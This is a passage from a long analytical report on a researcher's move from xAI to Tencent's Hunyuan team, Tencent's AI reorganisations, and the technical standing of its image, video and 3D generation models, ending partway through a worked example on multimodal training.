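Musk at first presented the departures as part of a plan. In a post quoted in *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus* (Oreskovic, 2026), he wrote that the February reorganisation was meant to "improve speed of execution" and "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He also told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones.

A month later Musk gave a harsher explanation. He wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from its foundations, and admitted that its coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also apologised to candidates xAI had rejected and began reviewing old applications with a colleague.

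Three of the four people expected to lead the new areas left almost at once. A planned reorganisation can explain layoffs, but not these departures, unless Musk changed the plan within weeks or the three disagreed with it.

Most of the people who left gave no reason. Ba thanked Musk and promised to "stay close as a friend of the team". But Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* cites a Financial Times report that Ba left after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the models. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a news report from February, quotes a former employee as saying "Safety is a dead org at xAI". It also quotes someone who was starting an AI infrastructure company, Nuraline, with other former xAI staff, and who complained that human errors can ruin a capable model. These critics had already left, and several had new companies to promote,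 but they describe problems that Musk leaves out when he talks about speed.

The Next Web went further and argued that xAI's trouble was organisational. In its view, Musk's management works well for building rockets and cars but badly in research, where the best people have plenty of other offers and little patience with instability. xAI had money and one of the largest computing clusters in the world, so a shortage of either could not explain the exits. In the same statement that introduced the SpaceXAI name, the company later announced that it would give Anthropic access to Colossus 1, one of its supercomputers. This fits the argument, because a company short of computing power would be unlikely to share it with a competitor, though xAI was also building a larger cluster at the time.

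But the co-founders didn't all leave for the same reason. Four of the 11 left before SpaceX bought the company, one of them because of ill health. The Next Web itself describes strong outside demand for researchers, with Meta reportedly offering some as much as $300 million over four years. Curry suggested that founders would want to cash in their shares after the merger. Bad management probably drove some people out, but people would have left even a well-run company for these other reasons.

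### Coding came first

xAI's priorities also moved away from images and video. Executives were already calling coding a priority in February. In training Grok 4.5, xAI put the model through hundreds of thousands of practice tasks, most of them in software engineering. In mid-August, days before the report about Lin, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion.

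At a meeting with Cursor's staff at about that time, Musk reportedly said that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries while xAI had "fallen behind", and that Cursor was there to help it catch up. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the account of the meeting that five unnamed insiders gave The Information.

The largest known cut on the multimodal side came three months later. In the first half of November, the company laid off around 60 people who worked on Imagine, most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* reported that a few stayed to keep the product running while the company concentrated on coding tools and Grok Bot, its new agent product.

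By then, someone who wanted to build video generators would have had better prospects elsewhere. There is no evidence that Lin saw this coming. The Imagine team still existed in August, and Lin reportedly worked on understanding, which a general model like Grok needs whatever happens to Imagine.

### Lin's own reasons

No source gives a reason for Lin's departure, and Yang's article does not describe how it came about. By Yang's dates, Lin stayed for about six months after the sale to SpaceX, through the loss of the last co-founders and probably through the share sale in June. This is some evidence against the merger or the February reorganisation as the cause, because an earlier exit would have been more likely if Lin had found either intolerable.

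The number of people leaving xAI cannot settle the question either. If 20 of every 100 researchers at an AI company left in an ordinary year, and turmoil raised that number to 40, half of those 40 would have left anyway, and a list of names would not show which half. xAI's real rates are unknown because no source gives the number of researchers it had to begin with. Tencent could also have made an offer good enough to attract Lin from a stable company.

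## How was Tencent reorganising its AI teams when Lin arrived?

When Lin reportedly joined Tencent in August 2026, Hunyuan's image and video teams had been in a new department for less than four weeks, and the person who ran image and video generation was leaving. Tencent had been reorganising this part of the company since the spring of 2025, and from December 2025 the changes put more and more of it under Yao Shunyu.

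### From two departments to one

In April 2025, Tencent divided its model builders into two departments. The language-model department worked on text and reasoning, and the multimodal department worked on images, video and 3D objects. According to Zimubang, the two ranked equally, and Tencent called the arrangement "dual-track" development.

Hu Han was in charge of multimodal models at the time. Tencent had hired Hu that January from Microsoft Research Asia, where Hu had worked for eight years after a doctorate at Tsinghua and a job at Baidu, according to Sanyan Finance (三言财经).

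Bo Liefeng joined Hunyuan in July 2025 and came to run the multimodal department. Later that year, Tencent moved Hu Han to Frontier, a research group in the language-model department, and narrowed the role to multimodal understanding. Bo presumably took over Hu Han's other responsibilities, though Zimu AI, which describes the move, doesn't say who did.

Hu Han's new manager was Yao. ZFinance's *独家｜腾讯混元多模态迎来新负责人，OpenAI田永龙将加盟* (2026) reports that Yao moved from OpenAI to Tencent in September 2025, but Tencent did not announce the appointment until December 17. If ZFinance is right, Yao had been at Tencent for about three months by then and could have managed Hu Han for part of that time.

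According to The Paper, the December announcement had Yao reporting to two executives. As chief AI scientist, Yao reported to Tencent's president, Martin Lau (刘炽平). As head of the language-model department and the new AI Infra department, Yao reported to Lu Shan (卢山), who runs Tencent's Technology and Engineering Group.

According to Li Wenyao's *架构重组、引入OpenAI顶尖人才 腾讯的AI战略要变了?*, AI Infra develops the systems that Tencent uses to train and run large models. Bo's department still ranked equally with Yao's language-model department. But if AI Infra served both, as its description suggests, Bo's researchers now depended on Yao for their training systems.

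On March 20, 2026, Tencent closed its nearly ten-year-old AI Lab, where Lin had once interned. Some of the lab's staff moved to the language-model department under Yao, and others went to a centre for joint projects with universities and industry. At about the same time, Jiang Jie (蒋杰), the Tencent vice president who had run Hunyuan in practice, handed that work over to Yao.

In July, Tencent merged the language-model and multimodal departments into the Foundation Model Department and put Yao in charge.

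| Date | Change | Who reported to whom |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Tencent sets up separate language-model and multimodal departments | The departments rank equally |
| Second half of 2025 | Hu Han moves to the language-model department and keeps only multimodal understanding | Hu Han to Yao |
| December 17, 2025 | Tencent announces Yao as chief AI scientist and head of two departments | Yao to Lau as chief scientist, and to Lu as department head |
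| March 20, 2026 | Tencent closes AI Lab | Staff who join the language-model department, to Yao |
| July 23 or 24, 2026 | Tencent merges the two departments | Bo to Yao, and Yao to Lu |
| September 9, 2026 (date of the news) | Tian Yonglong becomes head of Hunyuan multimodal | Tian to Yao |

Tencent probably announced the merger on July 23. Caixin's Chinese edition reported on July 24 that the announcement had come the previous afternoon, and a Yicai Global (2026) news flash that day also said "yesterday". Most later accounts date the merger to July 24, but these two reports are the closest to the event.

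The day of the merger announcement matters only for Hu Han, whose plan to resign and start a company became public the same afternoon. Hu Han was already talking to venture capital investors when the news came out, so the plan must have predated the announcement. Zimu AI puts the merger first, which makes the resignation look like a reaction. But someone that senior may have known about the merger in advance.

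### What the merger added

By July, Yao already controlled much of the work on multimodal understanding. Hu Han's group had been in the language-model department for months. People from AI Lab had joined it in March, when Tencent also moved the lab's computer vision and speech work into Hunyuan. Tencent hired Tian at the beginning of July to work on vision-language models and placed Tian in the language-model department too.

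The merger mainly gave Yao generation, the part of Hunyuan that Lin reportedly joined. If Lin had arrived in June with the same title, Lin would probably have worked in Bo's department instead of Yao's.

With the merger, Bo also went from being Yao's equal to reporting to Yao, according to Zimu AI. Zimu AI calls Bo "Linus" and lists earlier posts at Amazon, the finance arm of the retailer JD.com, and Alibaba.

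### Why Tencent merged the departments

Tencent said it wanted to make research and cooperation between the teams more efficient and to "explore the limits of full-modality model intelligence", in Yicai Global's translation. A full-modality model handles text, images, sound and video together. The efficiency goal would fit almost any merger, but the second goal is more specific, because there would be little point in splitting one model between separate departments.

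Outside observers have put more weight on Tencent's weaknesses. Caixin's English edition described the merger as an attempt to streamline research in a field where Tencent had yet to stand out. Its Chinese edition said Tencent was trying to correct the impression that it had fallen behind in multimodal AI.

Zimubang offers a more concrete explanation, which it calls the common view at the time. It says the two departments trained their models to different standards, so neither could easily use the other's techniques, and they wasted computing power. This is plausible, since teams that turn pictures into tokens in different ways, for example, can't simply plug in each other's work. But Zimubang doesn't name anyone who held this view, and Tencent has not confirmed it.

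Zimubang also gives a technical reason why separate multimodal departments may be outdated. Developers used to train a language model on text and then attach an image network through a small connecting layer. A separate team could build and improve that layer. In a native multimodal model, developers mix images and sound with the text from the start of pre-training, so the people who handle images have to work with the language team from the beginning.

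This argument explains Hu Han's transfer in 2025 better than the merger. Hu Han worked on understanding, which is the purpose of the connecting layer, while the department that Tencent dissolved in July mainly built generators. Tencent also had not reached the stage described in the argument, since the Hy4 preview it released a month later could read only text.

ByteDance made a similar change in August, moving its vision-language team into its language-model organisation, where the team became a sub-department for data, according to Zimubang. The two big competitors reorganised in the same direction within about a month, which suggests that Tencent did not merge its teams only because of poor results or internal politics.

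Yao's own aims probably played a part as well. *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* (Cheng, 2026), an article adapted from 36Kr, reports that Yao wanted to concentrate people and computing power on foundation models, with the language-model department in the lead. A Hunyuan researcher quoted in the article said that Yao had repeatedly pressed executives for more computing resources. Cheng also cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, which reported that after a bad batch of data set back the language model Hy3 in late May, Yao told the team, "Data is very important. If this happens again ..."

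These explanations could all be true. Before the merger, moving computing power from video generation to language models would have required an agreement between two equal departments or a decision by their superiors. After the merger, Yao could presumably make that decision alone, which could also be described as more efficient.

For someone in Lin's position, working in a generation team under Yao means easier access to the company's best language models and the people who train them. But Yao is also responsible for those models, and the team has to compete with language-model work for chips.

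### Tian replaced Hu Han

Tian Yonglong had a long record in computer vision before joining Tencent. Tian earned an undergraduate degree at Tsinghua, a master's at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a doctorate at MIT, then worked at Google from 2022 and at OpenAI from October 2024. Tian's research at OpenAI covered both understanding and generation. Yang summarises it as multimodal representation learning and autoregressive image generation, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

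Sources differ on how big Tian's initial role was. ZFinance's headline on July 8 already called Tian the new head of Hunyuan's multimodal work. On the same day, a source at Tencent told Yicai Global only that Tian would take part in developing vision-language models. Later in July, the 36Kr article that Cheng adapted reported that Tian would succeed Hu Han as head of that research.

If 36Kr was right, Hu Han already had a successor before Lin arrived, which is another reason to think Lin did not replace Hu Han.

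Tian received the larger title in September. Xinpiceng (新皮层), a technology publication of the Yicai group, reported that Tian was now formally "head of Hunyuan multimodal", answered to Yao, and had a place in the CEO and President's Office, where Yao is chief scientist. Yang relayed the report early on September 9.

Yicai therefore reported both the August forecast that Tian would become the de facto head and the September news that Tian had the title. The two stories may have come from the same person, so the second is weaker confirmation of the first than it seems. However, The Paper published the appointment as its own reporting later that morning, without crediting Yicai.

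Tian and Lin may have met at Google DeepMind. By Yang's dates, Lin started there in January 2024. The Paper reports that Tian joined in May of that year and left for OpenAI in October, so the two overlapped for about five months. Lin may also have known Hunyuan's Pang Tianyu, who graduated from Tsinghua's programme in mathematics and physics in 2017, a year before Lin finished the same course. Tian or Pang could have told Tencent about Lin, but there is no evidence that either did. These connections are weak evidence that they knew Lin, because DeepMind is large and many of Hunyuan's leaders studied at Tsinghua, including Hu Han, Tian, Pang and Yao.

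### Did Lin take over Zhong's work?

Zhong Zhao had the job closest to Lin's reported one. Zimu AI describes Zhong as head of multimodal foundation models, responsible for Tencent's two main generators, HunyuanImage and HunyuanVideo. On August 14, Zhong wrote on WeChat that the coming release might be Zhong's last on the two projects. Five days later, Yicai Global reported that Zhong had left but gave no date or reason.

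Yicai Global's title for Zhong and Yang's title for Lin describe nearly the same work. Tencent had also just merged two departments, citing efficiency, so it would be odd for it to start a second team for generation algorithms alongside Zhong's old one.

The timing also fits, though it has more than one explanation. Hiring a senior researcher from another company usually takes more than five days, so Tencent was probably talking to Lin before Zhong's post. Tencent may have known that Zhong was leaving and looked for a replacement, or it may have recruited Lin for a new role, and Zhong may have decided to leave once the plans for the team became clear.

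Lin may not have taken over all of Zhong's job, though. Lin's title refers only to algorithms, while Zhong was responsible for two product lines, according to Zimu AI. That role would also involve data, releases and a good deal of management. A smaller post would help explain why Yicai's source mentioned Zhong but not Lin.

Lin has probably taken over at least part of Zhong's work, most likely the research on how to build and train the generators. This is an inference from two titles and a few dates, and no report confirms it.

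### Who Lin probably reports to

Reports confirm that Tian answers to Yao, and Yao to Lu. Lin probably answers to Tian, but this is an inference from their titles: Tian's covers all of Hunyuan's multimodal work, and Lin's covers one part of it.

The best reason to be careful is that Hu Han ran only multimodal understanding after the 2025 transfer but still reported to Yao. Yao might want the same arrangement with the head of generation algorithms, especially while the department is new. Tian's title may also be broader than Tian's daily work, which began with vision-language models.

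The reporting line may also have changed soon after Lin arrived. In mid-August, Tian was officially responsible only for vision-language models, and it is unclear who ran generation. Yicai Global wrote on August 19 that Bo "primarily oversees the multimodal business" but would probably change roles. By September, people close to Tencent were saying that Bo had stopped managing front-line model work after the July merger and now ran the new department's operations with Wang Di (王迪). Lin's first manager could have been Bo if the August account is right, but was more likely Yao or Tian if the September account is.

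If Lin reports to Tian, Lin's work will depend on a manager who knows both understanding and generation and has only recently taken charge of generation. Tian would also be well placed to judge whether a specialist in understanding can run generation.

### Pang's departure

Another colleague, Pang Tianyu, left within three months. Pang had come from Sea AI Lab in Singapore early in the year to lead reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its better outputs) for multimodal models. TMTPost's *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan* reported that Pang worked in the Exploration Center of the multimodal department, so the merger brought Pang under Yao as well.

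On November 2, DoNews relayed a report that Pang had left and would most likely start a company. Pang had been at Tencent for less than nine months. In June, Pang's team had released UniRL, a set of training tools for image generators and models that understand images. Pang was still credited as an author when the team updated it in October.

Zimubang quotes a media report that Pang had lost the place in the organisation that Tencent first promised. The outlet itself thinks that people who had led independent teams now had to get used to contributing to someone else's. It also notes that Tencent had not taken away anyone's title. Pang has not publicly given a reason for leaving, and stayed for more than three months after the merger.

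Pang's departure may have affected Lin more directly than Hu Han's did. Pang's field included reinforcement learning for diffusion models, which overlaps with the work of anyone in charge of generation algorithms. Lin may have inherited some of that work or lost the person doing it.

Of the people known to have led parts of Hunyuan's multimodal work in February 2026, Hu Han, Zhong and Pang have left, and Bo has moved to operations. Each had less independence after the merger or could expect to, but that may not be why they left their posts, because the language-model side gained from the reorganisation and also lost a leader. Yao Xingcheng (姚星丞), who ran pre-training for Hunyuan's language models and is a different person from Yao Shunyu, left in July. Yang (2026), in *消息称前腾讯混元预训练负责人姚星丞，加入OpenAI前CTO所创AI公司*, relays a report that Yao Xingcheng joined the American start-up Thinking Machines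 Lab for considerably more than the tens of millions of yuan a year that Tencent was paying him.

Investor funding is enough to explain some of these exits. Hu Han left to start a company and Pang reportedly planned to, at a time when investors were eager to back researchers from large laboratories. But a reorganisation can make an offer of funding more attractive to someone whose role has just shrunk.

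No further change among Hunyuan's multimodal leaders appears to have become public between Pang's exit and early December. Tian still seems to be in charge, and there has been no report that Lin has left or changed jobs.

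## Where did Tencent's image and video models stand?

Lin's reported title, head of algorithms for multimodal content generation, names no product. The work most likely centres on HunyuanImage, which makes pictures, and HunyuanVideo, which makes short clips. Hunyuan also generates 3D objects and whole 3D scenes, and the title is broad enough to include those. In August 2026 the four families stood as follows:

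| Family | What it makes | Latest version | Date of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage | Pictures | 3.0 Instruct | January 2026 |
| HunyuanVideo | Clips of 5 to 10 seconds | 1.5 | November 2025 |
| Hy3D | Single 3D objects | 3.1 | By August 2026 |
| HY-World | 3D scenes to move around in | 2.0 | April 2026 |

### One model for reading and making pictures

Tencent released HunyuanImage 3.0 in September 2025. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a native multimodal model that both understands and generates images. The model is a "mixture of experts", a network with many parts that each handle only some of the tokens, so it uses only 13 billion of its more than 80 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use. At two bytes each, 80 billion parameters take up 160 gigabytes, far more than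 a consumer graphics card holds.

Tencent said the model was the largest open-source image generator at the time and rivalled the best earlier models. At launch, Tencent published only the image-generating part, so outsiders could not check how well the model understood images. The Instruct version of January 2026 added reasoning, according to Zimu AI. It can rewrite a user's prompt before drawing and can edit existing pictures.

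Tencent had one model for both image understanding and generation almost a year before Lin's reported arrival, even though its main language model could not yet read images. Someone with Lin's background would have been useful on HunyuanImage whatever Tencent planned next, so it is less odd that the company hired a specialist in understanding to work on generation.

### How HunyuanVideo turns noise into a clip

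The original HunyuanVideo, from December 2024, is a diffusion model for video. *YoCausal* (2026), a study of 13 open video generators, lists the model's standard output as 129 frames of 1280 by 720 pixels at 24 frames a second, or about 5.4 seconds.

The first step is compression. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the raw clip contains 1280 × 720 × 3 × 129, or about 357 million numbers. A separate network, the autoencoder, learns to compress video into a smaller grid and rebuild it. HunyuanVideo's autoencoder shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, so each grid measures 160 by 90 cells. The first frame gets its own grid, and every four frames after it share one. That makes 1 + 128/4 = 33 grids with 475,200 cells in total, and each cell holds a short list of numbers.

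Developers then train the main network on compressed clips with captions. They take a number x from a clip, draw a random number ε and mix the two:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

Here t is the share of noise, from 0 for the clean clip to 1 for nothing but noise. They do this for every number in the clip, with the same t. The network receives the noisy clip, the value of t and the caption, and has to estimate

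v = ε − x

which is the difference between the noise and the clip. Training reduces the average squared error of that estimate. Once the network has an estimate of v, the clean value follows, because z − tv = x.

To make a new clip, the software fills the grid with random numbers, sets t to 1 and runs the network. The first estimate is poor because pure noise could have come from any clip, so the estimate with the smallest average error is a blend of all the clips that fit the caption. The software therefore moves only partway towards the estimate, lowers t and runs the network again.

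Suppose that one number in the grid is 2 if the dog jumps to the left and −2 if it jumps to the right, that both are equally common in the training clips, and that the random starting value is 0.80. With four steps, a perfectly trained network would give these results:

| Share of noise (t) | Value before the step | Estimate of the clean value | Part of the distance moved | Value after the step |
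|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1/4 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1/3 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.99 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 2.00 | All | 2.00 |

A single step based on the first estimate would have ended at 0, with the dog blurred between left and right. The starting value was slightly closer to 2, and small steps increase that difference until only one direction is left. A starting value of −0.80 would have led to −2, so the same prompt can produce different clips.

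The prompt affects every step. If it includes the words "to the left", even the first estimate is close to 2. Developers often strengthen this effect by running the network with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference between the two estimates.

In a real clip, the network estimates all the cells together. It first groups them into tokens, commonly blocks of two by two cells, which gives the clip 118,800 tokens. Attention lets the dog's colour in one frame affect its colour in the next. It also accounts for much of the computation, because each layer compares about 14 billion pairs of tokens at every step. When t reaches 0, the autoencoder turns the finished grid back into frames.

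### HunyuanVideo 1.5 and its competitors

Tencent made the next version smaller. HunyuanVideo 1.5 has 8.3 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, and DoNews reported at its release on November 21, 2025 that it could run on a graphics card with 14 gigabytes of memory. (The parameters alone fill 16.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, so this must involve storing them less precisely or keeping some of them off the card.)

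According to the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent's researchers began with a model for still images and gradually trained it to make video. They also sped up the model's attention calculations and added a second network that enlarges the finished 480p or 720p video to 1080p.

In November 2025, Tencent's researchers wrote that HunyuanVideo 1.5 competed with leading closed systems and set a new standard among open ones. By August 2026, Yicai Global was describing Hunyuan's progress in multimodal AI as limited. HunyuanVideo 1.5 could not generate video and matching sound together from one prompt, and it still had problems matching lip movements to speech. ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou's Kling video business had all made breakthroughs in generating sound and picture together that year. ByteDance had released Seedance 2.0 and then 2.5.

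On November 25, the start-up Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which took first place in Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking, ahead of Seedance 2.5, according to 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026). MAGI-2 makes 30-second clips in one go, three times the maximum for HunyuanVideo 1.5. Users can guide it with up to ten images, five videos and five sound recordings. Sand.ai charges 0.5 yuan per second at 1080p, about a tenth of the price of Seedance 2.5.

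The ranking covers only one task, and the review was based on early access and a handful of prompts. Still, MAGI-2 is a particular problem for Tencent because Sand.ai plans to publish its weights, the files that let others run and adapt a model. HunyuanVideo has fallen behind Seedance on features, but it has the advantage that anyone can download it, unlike Seedance. Tencent would lose much of that advantage to an open model at the top of a ranking.

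### Why sound and picture are hard to make together

*HunyuanVideo* (2024), Tencent's report on the original model of that name, describes a separate model that produces sound for a finished video. In May 2025 Tencent released Avatar, a version of HunyuanVideo that animates digital people.

In theory, a company could make the picture first and add the sound afterwards. If v is the video and s is the soundtrack, then

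p(v, s) = p(v) × p(s | v)

so the chance of a particular clip with a particular soundtrack is the chance of the clip multiplied by the chance of that soundtrack given the clip. This works fairly well for the dog. The frame in which it hits the water fixes the moment of the splash, and the second model only has to supply a suitable noise.

Speech is harder because a generator trained on silent clips can't learn which lip movements go with which words. The lips it draws may not match any real sentence, let alone the one in the prompt, and adding a soundtrack afterwards can't fix that. Making the speech first solves this problem, but then the gestures, camera movements and splashes have to fit a recording made without any picture.

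A joint model removes noise from the picture and the sound at the same time, and each influences the other at every step. If a jump starts to form in the picture in the third second, a splash can start to form in the sound at the same moment.

The timing has to be very precise, though, because viewers can notice speech that runs ahead of the lips by as little as a twentieth of a second. In HunyuanVideo's compressed clip, one grid covers four frames, or a sixth of a second. A speaker's lips can close for a "p" and open again in less time than that, so a single grid may have to record the whole movement. Sound recorded at 48,000 samples a second has 8,000 samples in the same interval.

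Video clips also contain far more picture data than sound data. If the soundtrack takes up 50 tokens a second, a 5.4-second clip has about 270 sound tokens and 118,800 picture tokens. Sound would then make up about 0.2% of the average training error, so a model could get it badly wrong and barely raise that average. Developers have to give sound errors extra weight, but not so much that the picture suffers.

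Suitable training clips are also scarcer. Much online video has music or narration added in editing, so a model can't learn from it which movements make which sounds.

Lin combined sound and video in VX2TEXT, but that system reduced both to lists of names and dropped most of the timing, so it offers little help with lip synchronisation. Lin may have gained more relevant experience at Google or xAI, both of which make video with sound, but no source describes such work.

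### 3D objects and scenes

Yicai Global also wrote that Tencent had released no new multimodal model since HunyuanVideo 1.5. This is literally wrong, because Tencent released HY-World 2.0 in April 2026 and called it "A Multi-Modal World Model" in the title of its report. HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct, an upgrade of a model from the previous September, is a less clear exception. Yicai Global probably meant that neither HunyuanImage nor HunyuanVideo had a successor, which is true.

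A world model represents or simulates how a scene changes over time and in response to actions. Tencent uses the term for software that builds 3D scenes. HY-World 1.0, from July 2025, generated a 360-degree panorama, divided it into layers and rebuilt each layer in 3D, in a format that game developers could use. Zimu AI writes that users could not go far before the shapes began to drift. A later version, Voyager, generated video along with a map of distances from the camera for each frame, and used those distances to build the scene.

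*HY-World 2.0* (2026) describes a system that builds 3D scenes in four stages. The system generates a panorama from text or a single picture, then plans camera paths through the scene. It generates new views along those paths, using a memory of earlier views, and combines all the views into a scene made of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that together look like solid surfaces. It can also reconstruct 3D scenes from existing images. Tencent calls it an "offline" world model, meaning it builds the scene in advance instead of generating each frame as the user moves.

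HY-World depends partly on what video generators learn about how scenes look and move. If Lin's team improves HunyuanVideo, HY-World could benefit too, even if Lin isn't responsible for it.

Hy3D, which generates single 3D objects, has developed faster than the video line. The first version appeared in November 2024, and version 3.0, in September 2025, could represent an object on a grid of 1536 cells in each direction. Nearly all of the grid's roughly 3.6 billion cells lie inside the object or in the empty space around it. The surface of a cube that filled the grid would occupy only about 14 million cells, or 0.4%. A 3D generator can therefore avoid most of the work by storing only the cells near a surface, in what developers call a sparse representation.

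Tencent used this approach in Hy3D 3.6, released on November 27, 2026. According to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026), the model compresses an object's shape and texture into one shared sparse representation. Version 2.0 generated the shape first and painted it in a second stage. The new model also produces maps of an object's materials that artists can edit, and Tencent has built it into its own platforms for making games and films. Its usefulness for game production may be one reason Hy3D has kept advancing while HunyuanVideo has not.

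### Hy4 and the other releases since August

No new version of HunyuanImage or HunyuanVideo appears to have come out between Lin's reported arrival and early December. That includes the release that Zhong described in August as imminent. Hunyuan's other model lines were busier:

| Date in 2026 | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| August 28 | Hy4 preview | A larger language model, for text only |
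| November 4 | Hy4 | Visual understanding and the ability to operate a computer |
| November 13 | Hy Realtime | Spoken conversation, use of software tools and singing |
| November 16 | Hy4 flash | A cheaper model that keeps visual understanding |
| November 27 | Hy3D 3.6 | More detailed 3D objects with editable materials |

No source credits Lin with any of these models. Hy3D 3.6 most closely matches Lin's reported title, but three months would have been little time to shape such a model from the start.

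According to Tencent (2026), the Hy4 preview has 770 billion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and can take in more than a million tokens at once. The full version followed ten weeks later. Tencent published the weights for Hy4 flash on November 18 (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment*, 2026) and for Hy4 on November 20 (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026).

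Hy4 reads images but, unlike HunyuanImage, does not generate them. Tencent lists detailed image processing, the analysis of complex charts and visual mathematics among Hy4's new abilities. Hy4 can also operate programs by reading the screen, and Tencent trained it specifically on Blender, which artists use to make 3D scenes, and on design software for engineers. It can therefore help make a 3D scene of the dog and the pool in Blender, without diffusion. Some customers may find that more useful than a generated clip because they can change each object separately.

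Hy4's vision is new and still behind that of the best models. 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模，价格看齐DeepSeek，昇腾生态已联动* (2026) reports that Hy4 beat models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on several public tests of coding, search and office work, but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tencent acknowledged that Hy4 was far behind the top closed models, especially on Tencent's own hardest tests, and named answering questions about images as one of its weak areas. Companies rarely volunteer such results, so this is better evidence than the favourable scores in the press release.

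### Money and computing power

Lack of money does not explain the state of Tencent's video models. The company's capital spending was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, and its spending in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to Yicai Global. If the second quarter of 2025 was close to that year's quarterly average of 19.8 billion yuan, Tencent spent somewhat less than 60 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026.

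Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. That averages about 127 billion yuan a year, 60% more than Tencent spent in 2025, although Tencent was spending well above that rate in the second quarter of 2026. ByteDance is privately held and does not publish comparable accounts.

These totals reveal little about Lin's team because they include spending on servers for WeChat, Tencent's games and its cloud customers. Tencent does not publish the share that goes to Hunyuan or to image and video generation. Yao was reportedly still pressing executives for more computing power in the summer of 2026, so chips were scarce inside Hunyuan even as the company's spending rose.

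Tencent also needed those chips for WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work, which it switched to the language model Hy3 in July. Zimu AI reports that demand for computing power peaked on July 8, when more than half of requests had to queue, and that Tencent hurriedly added capacity. Tencent had good reason to put WorkBuddy first. According to DoNews, WorkBuddy had the most daily users of any such product in China in the first quarter. 财新网's *腾讯发布新模型混元Hy4 首次引入视觉理解能力* (2026) describes Tencent as building on an early lead in office assistants by designing its models and products together.

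A rough calculation shows what video costs by comparison. A network performs about two operations per parameter for each token. The original HunyuanVideo has 13 billion parameters and processes 118,800 tokens at every step, and 50 steps is a common setting. A five-second clip therefore takes

2 × 13 billion × 118,800 × 50 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

before counting attention, which adds a great deal more. Hy4 uses 49 billion parameters per token, so writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ operations. By this estimate, one short clip costs as much as 1,600 text answers. Office assistants narrow the gap, because a long task with many documents can run to a million tokens or more, but such a task may also replace hours of paid work.

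Video generation can cover its costs if customers accept the price. Seedance 2.5 costs about 5 yuan per second at 1080p, which is high enough for a competitor to undercut, and MAGI-2 now does so at a tenth of the price. A new HunyuanVideo would have to compete with MAGI-2 for customers and with WorkBuddy for chips.

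## Is Tencent turning from making images to understanding them?

Tencent's language and video teams would have less reason to compete for chips if one model could both understand and make pictures, because training it for one task might also improve the other. Developers disagree about whether this works. The answer affects what a specialist in understanding, such as Lin, could add to a team that builds generators.

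### Three ways to build a multimodal model

The cheapest way to give a language model sight is to attach a vision encoder, the network that turns squares of a picture into numbers, after the model has finished training on text. A connecting layer then converts each square's list of numbers, h, into the kind of vector the language model uses for words:

e = Wh + b

The layer learns W and b from examples. Unlike the category names in VX2TEXT, e doesn't have to match any real word, so it can carry details such as colour and position. Zimubang calls the layer "glue" and names LLaVA, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL2 as models of this type. Developers can save money by reusing an open-source encoder and a language model they already have.

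The drawback is that the language model can use only the details that the encoder passes on. Researchers are still working on this. *Mixture of Layers* (2026) describes a model with two vision encoders and a small network that selects, for each square, the encoder layers expected to be most useful for the question. The model scored 90.3 on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, compared with 82.4 for an earlier model with two encoders.

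In February 2026, Alibaba switched to a native multimodal model, Qwen3.5, which learns from pictures as well as text throughout pre-training. Alibaba has not released a separate general vision model since, according to Zimubang. A native multimodal model may still answer only in text.

The most ambitious design adds diffusion, so that the same system writes text one token at a time (autoregressively, or AR) and makes pictures by removing noise. HunyuanImage 3.0 uses this design. *UniRL*, the guide to Tencent's reinforcement learning tools (Wang, Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), lists it as "Unified AR + diffusion".

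TechNode gives the language part of the finished Hy4 the same parameter counts that Willison gave for the text-only preview in August, so Tencent probably added vision to a language model it had already built. It may instead have trained the model on pictures all along and left vision out of the preview, but no source describes the training in enough detail to tell.

### Why the two kinds of training conflict

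A unified model has to reduce two different errors. For text, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave "pool" a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69. For pictures, the error is the squared difference between the model's estimate of v, the gap between noise and picture, and the true value. Developers add the two together:

total error = text error + λ × picture error

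The weight λ sets how much pictures count. Each training step then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total.

Suppose that the model has only two parameters. The gradient is (3, 1) for the text error and (−2, 2) for the picture error. Lowering the second parameter reduces both errors, but lowering the first reduces the text error and raises the picture error. For a small step, the text error falls by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 units because of its own gradient, and changes by a further 4λ units in the wrong direction because 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4. The same calculation for pictures gives these results:

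| Weight on pictures (λ) | Change in text error | Change in picture error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | +4 |
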